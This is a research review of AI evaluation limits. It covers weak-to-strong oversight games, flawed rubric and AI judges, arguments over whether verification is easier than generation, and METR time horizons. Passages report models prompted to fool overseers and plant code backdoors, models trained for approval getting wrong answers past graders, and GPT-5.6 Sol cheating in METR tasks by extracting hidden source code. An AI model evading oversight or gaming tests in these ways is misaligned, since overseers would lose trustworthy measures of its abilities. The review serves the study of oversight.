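| Game | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
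|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The Guard improves, the Houdini hardly changes | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The Houdini improves much faster than the Guard | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Guard improves, the Houdini hardly changes | 9.4% |

The success rate was much higher in Debate than in the others, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. Success generally fell further as the gap grew, but in Debate it levelled off near 50%.

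The games are good evidence that the rules of a task affect how well a weaker overseer performs. In Debate, a more capable model gained little as a debater because its opponent was equally capable. In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect, so the steep rise in the models' ratings doesn't show that they became better at deception.

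The percentages are much weaker evidence about real oversight. They come from fitted lines rather than observed chains of models overseeing one another, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. The models tried to defeat the Guard because they were prompted to, and the backdoors were often obvious to humans. Another language model decided who won the Wargames, so that result also depends on an AI judge. The general ratings come from votes by people, who can prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one.

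The games also differ from ordinary grading, where the system being evaluated may not be trying to mislead anyone. Real oversight could therefore be easier than these games, but it could also be harder if a system hid its faults more skilfully than a prompted model does.

### Medical errors that leave the score unchanged

Rubrics are common in medical evaluation, where an answer can be good in many ways. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a serious error. They had a model insert one error, such as a wrong dose, into each of the answers that OpenAI's o3 model had given to questions from three medical benchmarks, leaving the rest of the answer largely unchanged. An AI grader then scored both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric.

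The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. On HealthBench, the best of them, the original answer beat the altered one in 59.9% of pairs, counting a tie as half a win. A rubric that could not distinguish the two would score 50%. Some altered answers scored higher than their originals.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They were especially confident about wrong doses and numerical thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics detected least reliably.

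Using a stronger grader did not solve the problem. When Farrow and colleagues regraded some pairs with two other models, ties were still the most common result. The main limitation was that the rubrics didn't mention the facts that the errors changed. For example, a rubric may include a criterion for recommending a drug but none for the dose.

Checking claims against web searches helped. On 380 tied pairs, this method found the inserted error and flagged it as unsupported about 78% of the time, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals.

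The errors were planted and may be easier or harder to detect than the ones models make naturally. The experiment is still strong evidence that a response can score highly on a rubric despite containing a dangerous mistake. It doesn't isolate the effect of a capability gap, because a grader can miss these errors even when it knows enough to recognise them.

### When a judge's errors change direction

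*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared four automatic evaluators on 2,160 attempts by AI agents to handle requests from airline and retail customers. The agents could change a database, for example by cancelling a booking, but company policy sometimes required them to refuse.

The benchmark's own grader compared the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. An AI judge read the conversation and the record of the agent's actions without a key, and another version of the judge also received the company's policy. The fourth evaluator, a simple rule, checked only whether the agent had changed the database when the task called for a change. Two people labelled 120 of the attempts independently and then settled their disagreements.

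The basic AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, agreed with the benchmark's grader only 56.2% of the time. Im weighted the human labels to represent all the attempts and estimated that the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of attempts and wrongly failed 1.8%, so it would have overstated the agents' success rate by about 38 points. Repeating its verdicts would not have revealed the problem, because it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice.

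The table compares this judge with stronger ones on the attempts people labelled. The AI judges in the table saw the full conversations, but the basic judge had seen shortened versions of the longest ones.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct attempts failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
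| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's grader | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol missed more than half of the forbidden changes when it judged without the policy, but rejected most correct work when it was given the policy. A correction calibrated on one set-up would be badly wrong for the other. Without the policy, Sol wrongly passed about 13% of attempts and wrongly failed another 13%, so its average score was almost right even though about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong.

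None of the AI judges was significantly better than the simple rule at judging whether the agent had completed the task. The rule had an advantage because it used the answer key to determine whether a change was appropriate, but it couldn't detect when a change of the right kind had the wrong details.

The human labels have weaknesses too. Im and a colleague did the labelling, and they often disagreed about policy compliance. The agents were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which are much older than Sol, so Sol's errors did not come from judging a stronger system. The study therefore shows how much a judge's errors can depend on its model and prompt, but not how they grow with a capability gap.

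### Shared errors and self-preference

Dorner and colleagues cite experiments in which models rated their own outputs more favourably than those of other models. A preference for familiar wording could cause this, and so could shared mistakes. Hiding which model wrote an answer, or having another model rewrite it in a different style, may reduce the effect of familiar wording. But a judge that makes the same factual error as the system will still accept the answer.

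Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answers, especially models from the same company. In the extreme case, a judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the system it grades accepts every answer, like the useless judge in the last row of the earlier table.

Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a panel of judges. Suppose that each of three judges misses 20% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses 10.4%. But if all three always miss the same 10% of wrong answers, and the rest of their mistakes are independent, the vote misses about 13%. Adding more judges of this kind could bring the figure close to 10% but never below it.

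### Checking the checker

An evaluator who uses a second AI system to measure a judge's errors also needs to know the second system's errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example from code review. Human experts had scored only 15 of the 54 test cases, so a model calibrated on those 15 labeled the other 39. A judge's agreement with the full set of labels was therefore mostly agreement with another model. All the agents and judges also came from one model family, which makes shared errors harder to rule out.

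*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used a small language model to decide whether a judge's complaint pointed to the right part of a text, and no human audited those decisions. The paper sensibly gave more weight to results that didn't depend on the small model.

This regress has to end with evidence that the evaluator trusts for a reason other than a model's approval. Human labels can provide that evidence where people know the answer, although Luo and Gao found that their human reference labels needed revision. Mechanical checks and real outcomes can provide it for some tasks.

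Evaluators can also test a judge by planting errors in answers, because they then know where the mistakes are. Someone still has to establish that each change makes the answer worse, and a judge that catches planted errors may miss the subtler ones that a more capable system makes.

### Whether graders can improve fast enough

There is some evidence that graders improve along with the systems they grade. In Im's sample, people found 53 attempts in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. GPT-4.1 mini caught between 6 and 9 of these, depending on its set-up, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 without the policy. Guards also improved with general capability in three of the four oversight games. Better methods can help too, as OSVerify did by examining possible errors in proofs one at a time.

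But a grader has to improve at the particular task, and at least as fast as the system, to keep its advantage. Suppose a judge makes mistakes on 5% of answers and the system on 10%. Under the theorem's assumptions about sampling, each trusted label could be worth up to four. If the next system makes mistakes on only 5% of answers and the judge doesn't improve, the limit falls to two.

General progress in AI is not enough evidence that graders are keeping up with the systems they grade. GPT-5.6 Sol was a stronger model than GPT-4.1 mini, but it rejected 40 of 55 correct attempts when the policy was in its prompt. GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts when it graded more capable OpenAI models. Evaluators therefore need new trusted labels for a random sample of each new system's answers, to compare with grades from the same judge and prompt used in the full evaluation.

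When people can no longer supply those labels, a stronger judge could be right about answers that everyone else misjudges, but its agreement with other models would not show that it is right. People may still be able to determine narrower facts. In Im's experiment, knowing whether each request should change the database was enough to catch all 11 forbidden changes, though someone had to understand the company's policy well enough to record the right answer.

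## Arguments that evaluation can keep pace

Researchers who expect evaluation to keep pace with AI argue that checking work is nearly always easier than doing it. Others have designed evaluations that don't require anyone to check a whole answer.

### Why checking might be easier than producing

The argument is most exact in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. One problem in NP is to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Checking a proposed trip through 20 towns means looking up 20 roads, but there can be about 60 million billion trips to choose from. Nobody has found a method that is fast for every map, and most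 computer scientists believe none exists, which would mean P and NP are different.

Language models can show the same imbalance. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained models to recognise valid round trips of this kind, and the models learned to recognise them accurately but not to produce them.

Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, argue that checking ordinary work is generally easier than doing it. Christiano has argued that it is much easier in nearly every field of research and development. For example, testing whether a computer chip is good takes far less work than designing and building one. If he is right, people can hand research to AI systems and judge the results themselves.

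Leike, then at OpenAI, made a similar case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Sports fans can tell who is winning, buyers can compare phones they could never build, and employers can judge work in much less time than it took to do. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, though two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time.

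Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives a more qualified version in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some claims take far longer to check than to make, such as the claim that a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people, which would take years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

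Wei also points out that evaluators can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. This works well when somebody can write them. But on the hardest tasks, writing them takes the same scarce expertise as checking the answers without them, so the difficulty only moves to an earlier stage.

### Where checking is just as hard

John Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the appeal to complexity theory proves little. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so if P and NP differ, it follows only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will halt.

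A reply below the post argues that evaluators don't need to handle every possible program, because they can send back any program whose behaviour isn't obvious and ask for a clearer one. This policy relies on evaluators noticing which cases are unclear, and a system trying to deceive them would look for programs whose behaviour seems obvious but isn't. Leike accepts that deliberately misleading work may be much harder to evaluate. He gives the example of a hidden fault that someone can plant in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it.

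Deception doesn't have to be intentional. According to a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, selecting research because it looks promising to a reviewer also favours research that fools the reviewer. This happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where graders accepted more wrong answers from models trained to win approval.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on computer security. Both accept that showing a program has no security holes can be harder than writing a secure program. But once somebody points to a particular hole, others can usually confirm it. If they can't follow the explanation, the person who found the hole can demonstrate it by attacking the program. One participant looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once someone pointed them out. Leike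 relies on the same idea in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where a second model suggests possible bugs and a person decides whether each one is real, although confirming individual bugs can't show that none are left.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argues that for many tasks, nobody can state what a right answer would be. For example, someone choosing a refrigerator can't write a test for which one best serves their long-term values. Wentworth believes that most of the things in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid but didn't know to look for. He says Christiano thinks such cases are rare, though one commenter called his account of the disagreement inaccurate. Wentworth's evidence is personal, and another commenter reported the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever design.

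Factual questions are another hard case because a grader may have to know a date to check it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment with one family of models that found no advantage for checking over answering on such questions, but argues that this probably does not hold for facts in general. Even a model that produces right answers may fail to identify them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures this shortfall as the share of questions with at least one right attempt minus the share for which a checker selects a right answer. If ten attempts at each question include a right answer for 80% of the questions and the checker selects one for 60%, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

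The dispute looks different for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Example | Is checking easier? |
|---|---|---|
| A program can test the solution against a fixed rule | A round trip, a formal proof | Yes, often by a very wide margin |
| One error is enough to refute the answer | A written proof, a computer program | Yes for confirming an error, often no for ruling out all errors |
| The answer is a fact or a routine calculation | A date, a long sum | Hardly, unless the evaluator has a trusted source |
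| The evaluator can't fully state the goal | The best refrigerator for someone | Often no |
| The evidence doesn't exist yet | A new diet | No, until somebody runs the experiment |

Christiano and Leike are right about the first kind of task, and Wentworth is right about the last two. Much of the work people want from AI, including software and mathematics, is of the second kind, where the outcome depends on whether anyone finds the errors.

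### Critique-resilient benchmarking

Marro and colleagues designed critique-resilient benchmarking for tasks where someone can prove an error without checking the whole answer. They presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 and compare it to a courtroom. An answer counts as correct if no challenger has shown that it is wrong. A challenger must supply a witness, which is a short piece of evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test. Each round involves two models, A and B:

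1. A writes a question and answers it.
2. B can object that A's answer is wrong or that the question has no definite answer. If the objection succeeds, the evaluators drop the question.
3. B answers the question. If B gives up, A wins.
4. A either accepts B's answer, which means B wins, or claims that it contains a specific error and supplies a witness.
5. A and B can debate the claim for up to five turns each.
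6. The other models vote on the claim. If they all agree, their verdict stands. If they don't, people judge that one claim, and they drop the round if they can't reach a decision.

A version of the Bradley–Terry model then converts the results into ratings. The chance that B's answer survives is

1/(1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

where β is B's strength at answering, α is the usual difficulty of A's questions, and δ is how much harder this question is than A's others. When β equals α + δ, the chance is 50%. The ratings come entirely from who beat whom, so nobody has to label a question as easy or hard.

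Marro and colleagues tested the method on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it. Given up to five attempts per area, the four strongest models produced a valid question in all 44, but GPT-3.5 did so in only eight. Of the 352 questions, 271 were kept. The experiment took 90 hours of human labour and cost about $2,300 in model fees.

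In one round, a model confused two measures of the size of a mathematical operator and admitted the mistake during the debate. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, voted to reject the criticism of the answer but explained that it was valid. Other judges had upheld it, so the case went to a person, who had to decide only whether the answer had named the wrong measure.

The ratings predicted results on unseen questions with 92% accuracy, compared with 65% for a method that used only the overall success rate. The models' ranking also had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their rankings in three established mathematics contests, where 1 would be an identical order. This is a weaker test than it seems, because four of the models scored above 80% in every contest and the other four scored below 30%. Separating these two groups and ordering the models within each at random would give an average correlation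 of 0.76.

Marro and colleagues also had each model replace the human judges as final adjudicator. GPT-3.5's decisions left the ranking of answerers unchanged, and no model's decisions did more than swap two adjacent answerers. They conclude that judging a specific claim is easier than writing or answering the questions. However, people had ruled on only 44 of about 620 disputed answers, and on 17 disputes about the questions themselves, so replacing them could not have changed the ranking much. Judges also had instructions to treat an answerer's concession as confirming the criticism. A weak judge can recognise a concession without understanding the mathematics, but a more capable answerer might defend its mistakes instead.

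### What surviving criticism leaves open

An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 questions right and critics expose 14 of its 20 mistakes. The evaluators accept 86 answers, 7% of which are wrong. If a better system gets 90 right but critics expose only 2 of its 10 mistakes, the evaluators accept 98 answers, and the share that are wrong rises to 8%. The evaluators still rank the better system higher, but they measure its lead as 12 points when it is actually 10.

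In the experiment, nearly every accepted answer had only one critic. B won 1,226 rounds, 1,201 of them because A accepted its answer. The four weaker models wrote 95 of the 271 surviving questions, so they were the only critics of much stronger models' answers to those questions. Marro and colleagues define correctness relative to the evaluator's set of critics, so a larger set would be a stricter test.

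More critics won't help if they all make the answerer's mistake, and language models often make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can also make the judges uphold a false criticism, and people never reviewed the 566 criticisms that the models upheld unanimously.

Some errors can't be proved with a short piece of evidence. For example, a legal brief might leave out the best argument, or a policy analysis might give too little weight to a risk. Marro and colleagues accept that the method fits mathematics and code much better than ethics or creative writing.

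Nobody has yet tested the method on systems that surpass the human judges. The conference summary says the rankings held even when the human judges were weaker than the systems, but the experiment used weak models in place of such judges. The human judges who took part could use any tool and skip questions outside their competence. The method may still work with a wider capability gap, since a counterexample is often easy to confirm, but the experiment can't show how wide the gap could be.

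### Consistency checks

Fluri and colleagues remove the need for a critic by looking for sets of a model's answers that cannot all be right under rules people understand.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" found chess engines that gave opposing evaluations to positions that are equivalent under the rules. Suppose an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning in one position and a 40% chance in its mirror image, where every move has a mirrored equivalent. The true chance is the same in both, so an evaluator who can't tell who is winning still knows that at least one estimate is wrong by 15 percentage points or more.

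Their other test used forecasts, whose right answers don't exist yet. A world record can only improve, but GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would improve and then get worse. Probabilities can also contradict each other. If a system gives a 60% chance that someone will break a record by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035, the forecasts can't both be right, because a record broken by 2030 is also broken by 2035. Someone who trusted both numbers might pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the record falls by 2030 and sell the same bet on 2035 for 50 cents, losing at least 10 cents whatever happened.

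These checks can prove that some answers are wrong, but not that any answer is right. An engine that gave White a 50% chance in every position would pass the mirror test perfectly but be useless. The test would also miss a systematic mistake, for example if KataGo failed to detect the threat to its ring of stones on both the original and mirrored boards. Developers could also train a system to be consistent without making it more accurate, so a falling number of contradictions is weak evidence of progress.

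### Judging by real outcomes

Evaluators can act on an answer and see what happens instead of judging the answer itself. They can find out whether a drug helps patients or a bridge stands even if no one understands the design. Unlike an expert's opinion, this evidence doesn't get weaker as the system becomes more capable.

Evidence about outcomes can be slow and expensive to collect. Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment that raises survival from 80% to 82%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 6,000 patients in each group. Rare failures take even longer to appear. A bridge that would collapse in a once-in-a-century flood has about a 90% chance of standing through its first ten years.

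Some answers are too dangerous to test by using them. Running a program is normally the quickest way to find out whether it works, but Leike points out that this isn't safe if the code might be designed to break out of its test environment. People would have to review the code first, and he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. The same problem applies to a bridge or drug whose failure would kill people, which is why engineers and regulators demand other evidence first.

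An outcome may also fail to show who was responsible for it. Wentworth imagines a product made by 100 workers that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. If the product fails, the worker who made one connector can't tell whether it caused the failure. If each worker is right 99% of the time, the product works about 37% of the time, and replacing one worker with a flawless one raises this by less than half a percentage point. An AI system that contributed one part of a large project would be just as hard to evaluate from whether the project succeeded. Outcomes are therefore most useful when people can repeat a task many times, change only the AI system, and tolerate the failures.

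### Measuring people and AI together

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating teams of people and AI systems by measuring how much more people can achieve with an AI system than without it. Their main concern is that benchmarks which pit AI against people encourage developers to build replacements for human workers.

Their suggested first experiment uses real problems from open-source software projects. One group of developers would work alone, another would work with AI in real time, and a third would hand tasks to the AI and revise the results later. The AI would also work alone. The researchers would measure how many problems each arrangement solved, how long it took, and whether the developers were right when they accepted or overruled the AI's suggestions. They would also test the developers without AI before and after the experiment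 to see whether their skills had changed.

Evaluators could directly measure how well human oversight works by checking when people overrule the AI. In Huang and colleagues' study of research reports, a benchmark of the AI checker alone would not have shown how much it helped the specialists or which mistakes they shared with it.

Team evaluation still needs a way to grade the team's work. For software, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using tests and reviewers' decisions, both of which can be wrong for the reasons described earlier. They acknowledge that the results depend on participants' skill at using AI, and that experiments with people are slow and expensive. Simulated users would be cheaper but may not reproduce human biases and fatigue. Systems that work without help, such as self-driving cars, still need their own tests, which Kulveit and colleagues do not propose abandoning.

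### What each approach assumes

| Approach | What has to be true | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking answers directly | The grader can recognise a right answer that it couldn't produce | Convincing mistakes |
| Critique-resilient benchmarking | A critic finds each error and can prove it with evidence the judges understand | Mistakes that the critics share, and faults with no short witness |
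| Consistency checks | People know rules that right answers must obey | Mistakes that are consistent with one another |
| Real outcomes | People can safely act on the answer, wait for the result and trace it to the system | Rare or delayed failures, and effects that nobody measures |
| Human–AI teams | The participants resemble real users, and someone can grade the team's work | Mistakes that neither the team nor the grader notices |

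Critics and consistency checks can give results within days, but they count only the errors they find. If they find fewer errors in a new system than in the last one, the new system may be more accurate, or its errors may be harder to find. Real outcomes could show which is true, though perhaps only after the developer has replaced both systems.

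## How evaluator limits distort the measured pace of AI progress

Forecasters and policymakers often care more about how fast scores are rising than about any single score. Grading errors distort the measured pace when they affect newer systems differently from older ones. Even a fixed number of wrong answer keys can make steady progress look as if it is ending.

### A plateau made of wrong keys

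Suppose a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 10% of questions and no system ever gives the same wrong answer as the key. Each system then gets credit for only 90% of its right answers. The table shows four successive systems, each making half as many mistakes as the one before.

| True accuracy | Recorded score | True error rate | Recorded error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 20% | 28% |
| 90% | 81% | 10% | 19% |
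| 95% | 85.5% | 5% | 14.5% |
| 97.5% | 87.75% | 2.5% | 12.25% |

The true error rate halves each time, but the recorded rate falls by 32%, then 24%, then 16%. Someone who trusted the answer keys would conclude that progress was slowing and that about an eighth of the questions were still too hard.

Suppose four successive systems score 72%, 81%, 85.5% and 87.75% on a test where the highest possible score is 90%. An evaluator who knew this ceiling could see that the scores fall short of it by 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 points, so each system makes half as many mistakes as the one before. But a small error in estimating the ceiling would badly distort this trend. If the evaluator put it at 88%, the shortfalls would be 16, 7, 2.5 and 0.25 points, and the last system would seem to make a tenth as many mistakes as the third.

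### Errors in both directions

Most of the errors described so far are unlikely to stay constant as systems improve.

| Source of error | Effect on the score | Effect on the measured pace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Usually too low | Progress seems to stall near the ceiling |
| Rejected correct answers | Too low | Too slow if better systems give more answers that graders don't recognise |
| Too few hard tasks | Too low for the best systems | Too slow, because the best systems look alike |
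| Persuasive wrong answers | Too high | Too fast if newer systems are more convincing |
| Leaked questions | Too high | Too fast if newer systems have seen more of them |
| Undetected cheating | Too high | Too fast if newer systems cheat more |

Several of these problems can affect the same benchmark, as unfair tests and leaked solutions did in SWE-bench Verified, so a score alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

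Evaluators can also misjudge progress by choosing tasks that are easy to grade. According to Epoch AI, reasoning benchmarks usually consist of text-only tasks that experts can finish in several hours and that have easily graded answers. It considers this approach obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of these features, but acknowledges that the alternatives take more time and money. If AI improves faster on easily graded work than on other work, even a perfectly graded benchmark can give a misleading picture of overall progress.

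### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can do, so it can keep rising as long as there are longer tasks to try. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually from the geometric mean of successful timed attempts. An AI agent then tries each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. In a March analysis, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to the results, which is equivalent to

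chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

METR's task suite has too few long tasks to measure the best models well. When METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks in January, 31 were at least eight hours long. Only five of those had measured human completion times, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. No task is over 30 hours, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

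Long tasks are expensive to build because each must be self-contained and have a success criterion that a program can check. They are also expensive to time, since a 20-hour task takes an expert half a working week, and METR doesn't use the time if the expert fails. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the small number of tasks even in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell. That range contained only 14.

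The estimated task lengths are also rough. METR calculates that 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which probably raises the measured horizons of the best models. One correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

The choice of curve can also make a model's estimated horizon fall when its record improves. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but this fell to nine when METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which stretched it further into the range with little data. Using only private tasks also lowered the estimate, to about seven hours. Training on the public tasks could cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not done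 this, and METR suspects that a few tasks that suited the model explain it.

### The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon

If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every time horizon would double and the pace of growth would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating human completion times as uncertain, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change individual horizons much more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

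The reanalysis could not test whether METR used stronger people for harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would seem too short, and METR would underestimate how fast horizons had grown.

Changing the tasks can also change the measured pace. When METR expanded its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimate fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. The shorter doubling time raises the implied growth from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold.

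Equal increases in an AI's time horizon may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) let the relation between a task's length for humans and its difficulty for AI vary. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier horizons may therefore have occurred because longer tasks in that range were barely harder for AI.

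### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

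| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a system cheats, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the system, and counting it as a success may overestimate it. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks where it most needed data. The highest time-horizon estimate from these methods is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

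METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That approach is reasonable when a measurement fails, but the trend would be a poor guide to a system that had departed from it.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20 and describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially.

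### Joining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks so that evaluators can follow progress after individual ones saturate. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch links two benchmarks through models tested on both. If those models score 90% on one and 20% on the other, Epoch assigns the second a higher difficulty. It can then compare an old model tested only on the easier benchmark with a new one tested only on the harder benchmark.

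This works best with scores near the middle of the range. By the formula, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as about 18 times as much added capability as a rise from 50% to 51%. On a test with 43 problems, solving 42 instead of 41 counts for about as much as solving 28 or 29 instead of 21. If a model solves all 43, that test alone can't put an upper limit on its capability.

Once the hardest benchmarks saturate, differences between the best models therefore depend on a handful of questions. Wrong answer keys distort comparisons even more at this stage. In the earlier example, the step from 95% to 97.5% accuracy would appear only about a quarter as large on the index's scale as it really is. A harder benchmark can restore the missing range, but if only a few models have useful scores on both the old and new tests, an error in linking the two shifts the estimates for every later model.

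FrontierMath Tier 4 shows that a hard benchmark may not last long. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The corrections can't explain most of that rise. Even if no model could have passed any of the 38% of problems that Epoch corrected or removed, a 5% score on the full test would have meant only about 8% on the remaining problems. But in that case, no model could have scored above 62% on the uncorrected test, and Astra's progress would have seemed to stop there.

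METR's time-horizon suite had a similar problem. METR expanded it in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new version nearly saturated.

Rapid saturation is weaker evidence of rapid progress than it may seem, because benchmark builders choose tasks that models may soon solve. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. A steady gain in capability also produces an uneven rise in scores. Under the ECI's formula, equal gains in capability could raise a model's score from 5% to 12%, 28%, 51%, 74%, 89% and 96%. The larger jumps in the middle and the smaller one at the end don't mean that progress has sped up or slowed down.

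### Whether checkable tasks overstate progress

If a program can grade a task, developers can use that task to train a model as well as to test it. METR therefore argues that a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overestimate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones laboratories use for training, which is hard to achieve.

Results on less tidy work support this. Besides the lower scores under maintainer review, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America reports that in its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests cover work that automatic graders usually miss, but they depend on people being able to recognise good work.

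Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark projections with data on work inside AI companies. He finds that models handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Projections from the ECI and METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer.

Some of that difference comes from the human completion times. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If specialists were ten times faster, the benchmarks would overstate the horizon by a factor of only three or four.

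An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible requests. If 10% of requests were too ambiguous for anyone to complete, a system would have to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, the impossible requests would cut its 80% horizon by about 69% and its 50% horizon by 31%. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such problems and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't much change his conclusions.

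The evidence that benchmarks overstate the pace of progress is weaker. METR found exponential trends in several other fields similar to the one in software, although time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. But METR's method needs a pass or fail for every task, so it can't measure how fast AI is improving at work that nobody can reliably grade.

OpenAI's internal data come closer to testing this. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long. At those success rates, the length of task that agents could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original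 trend.

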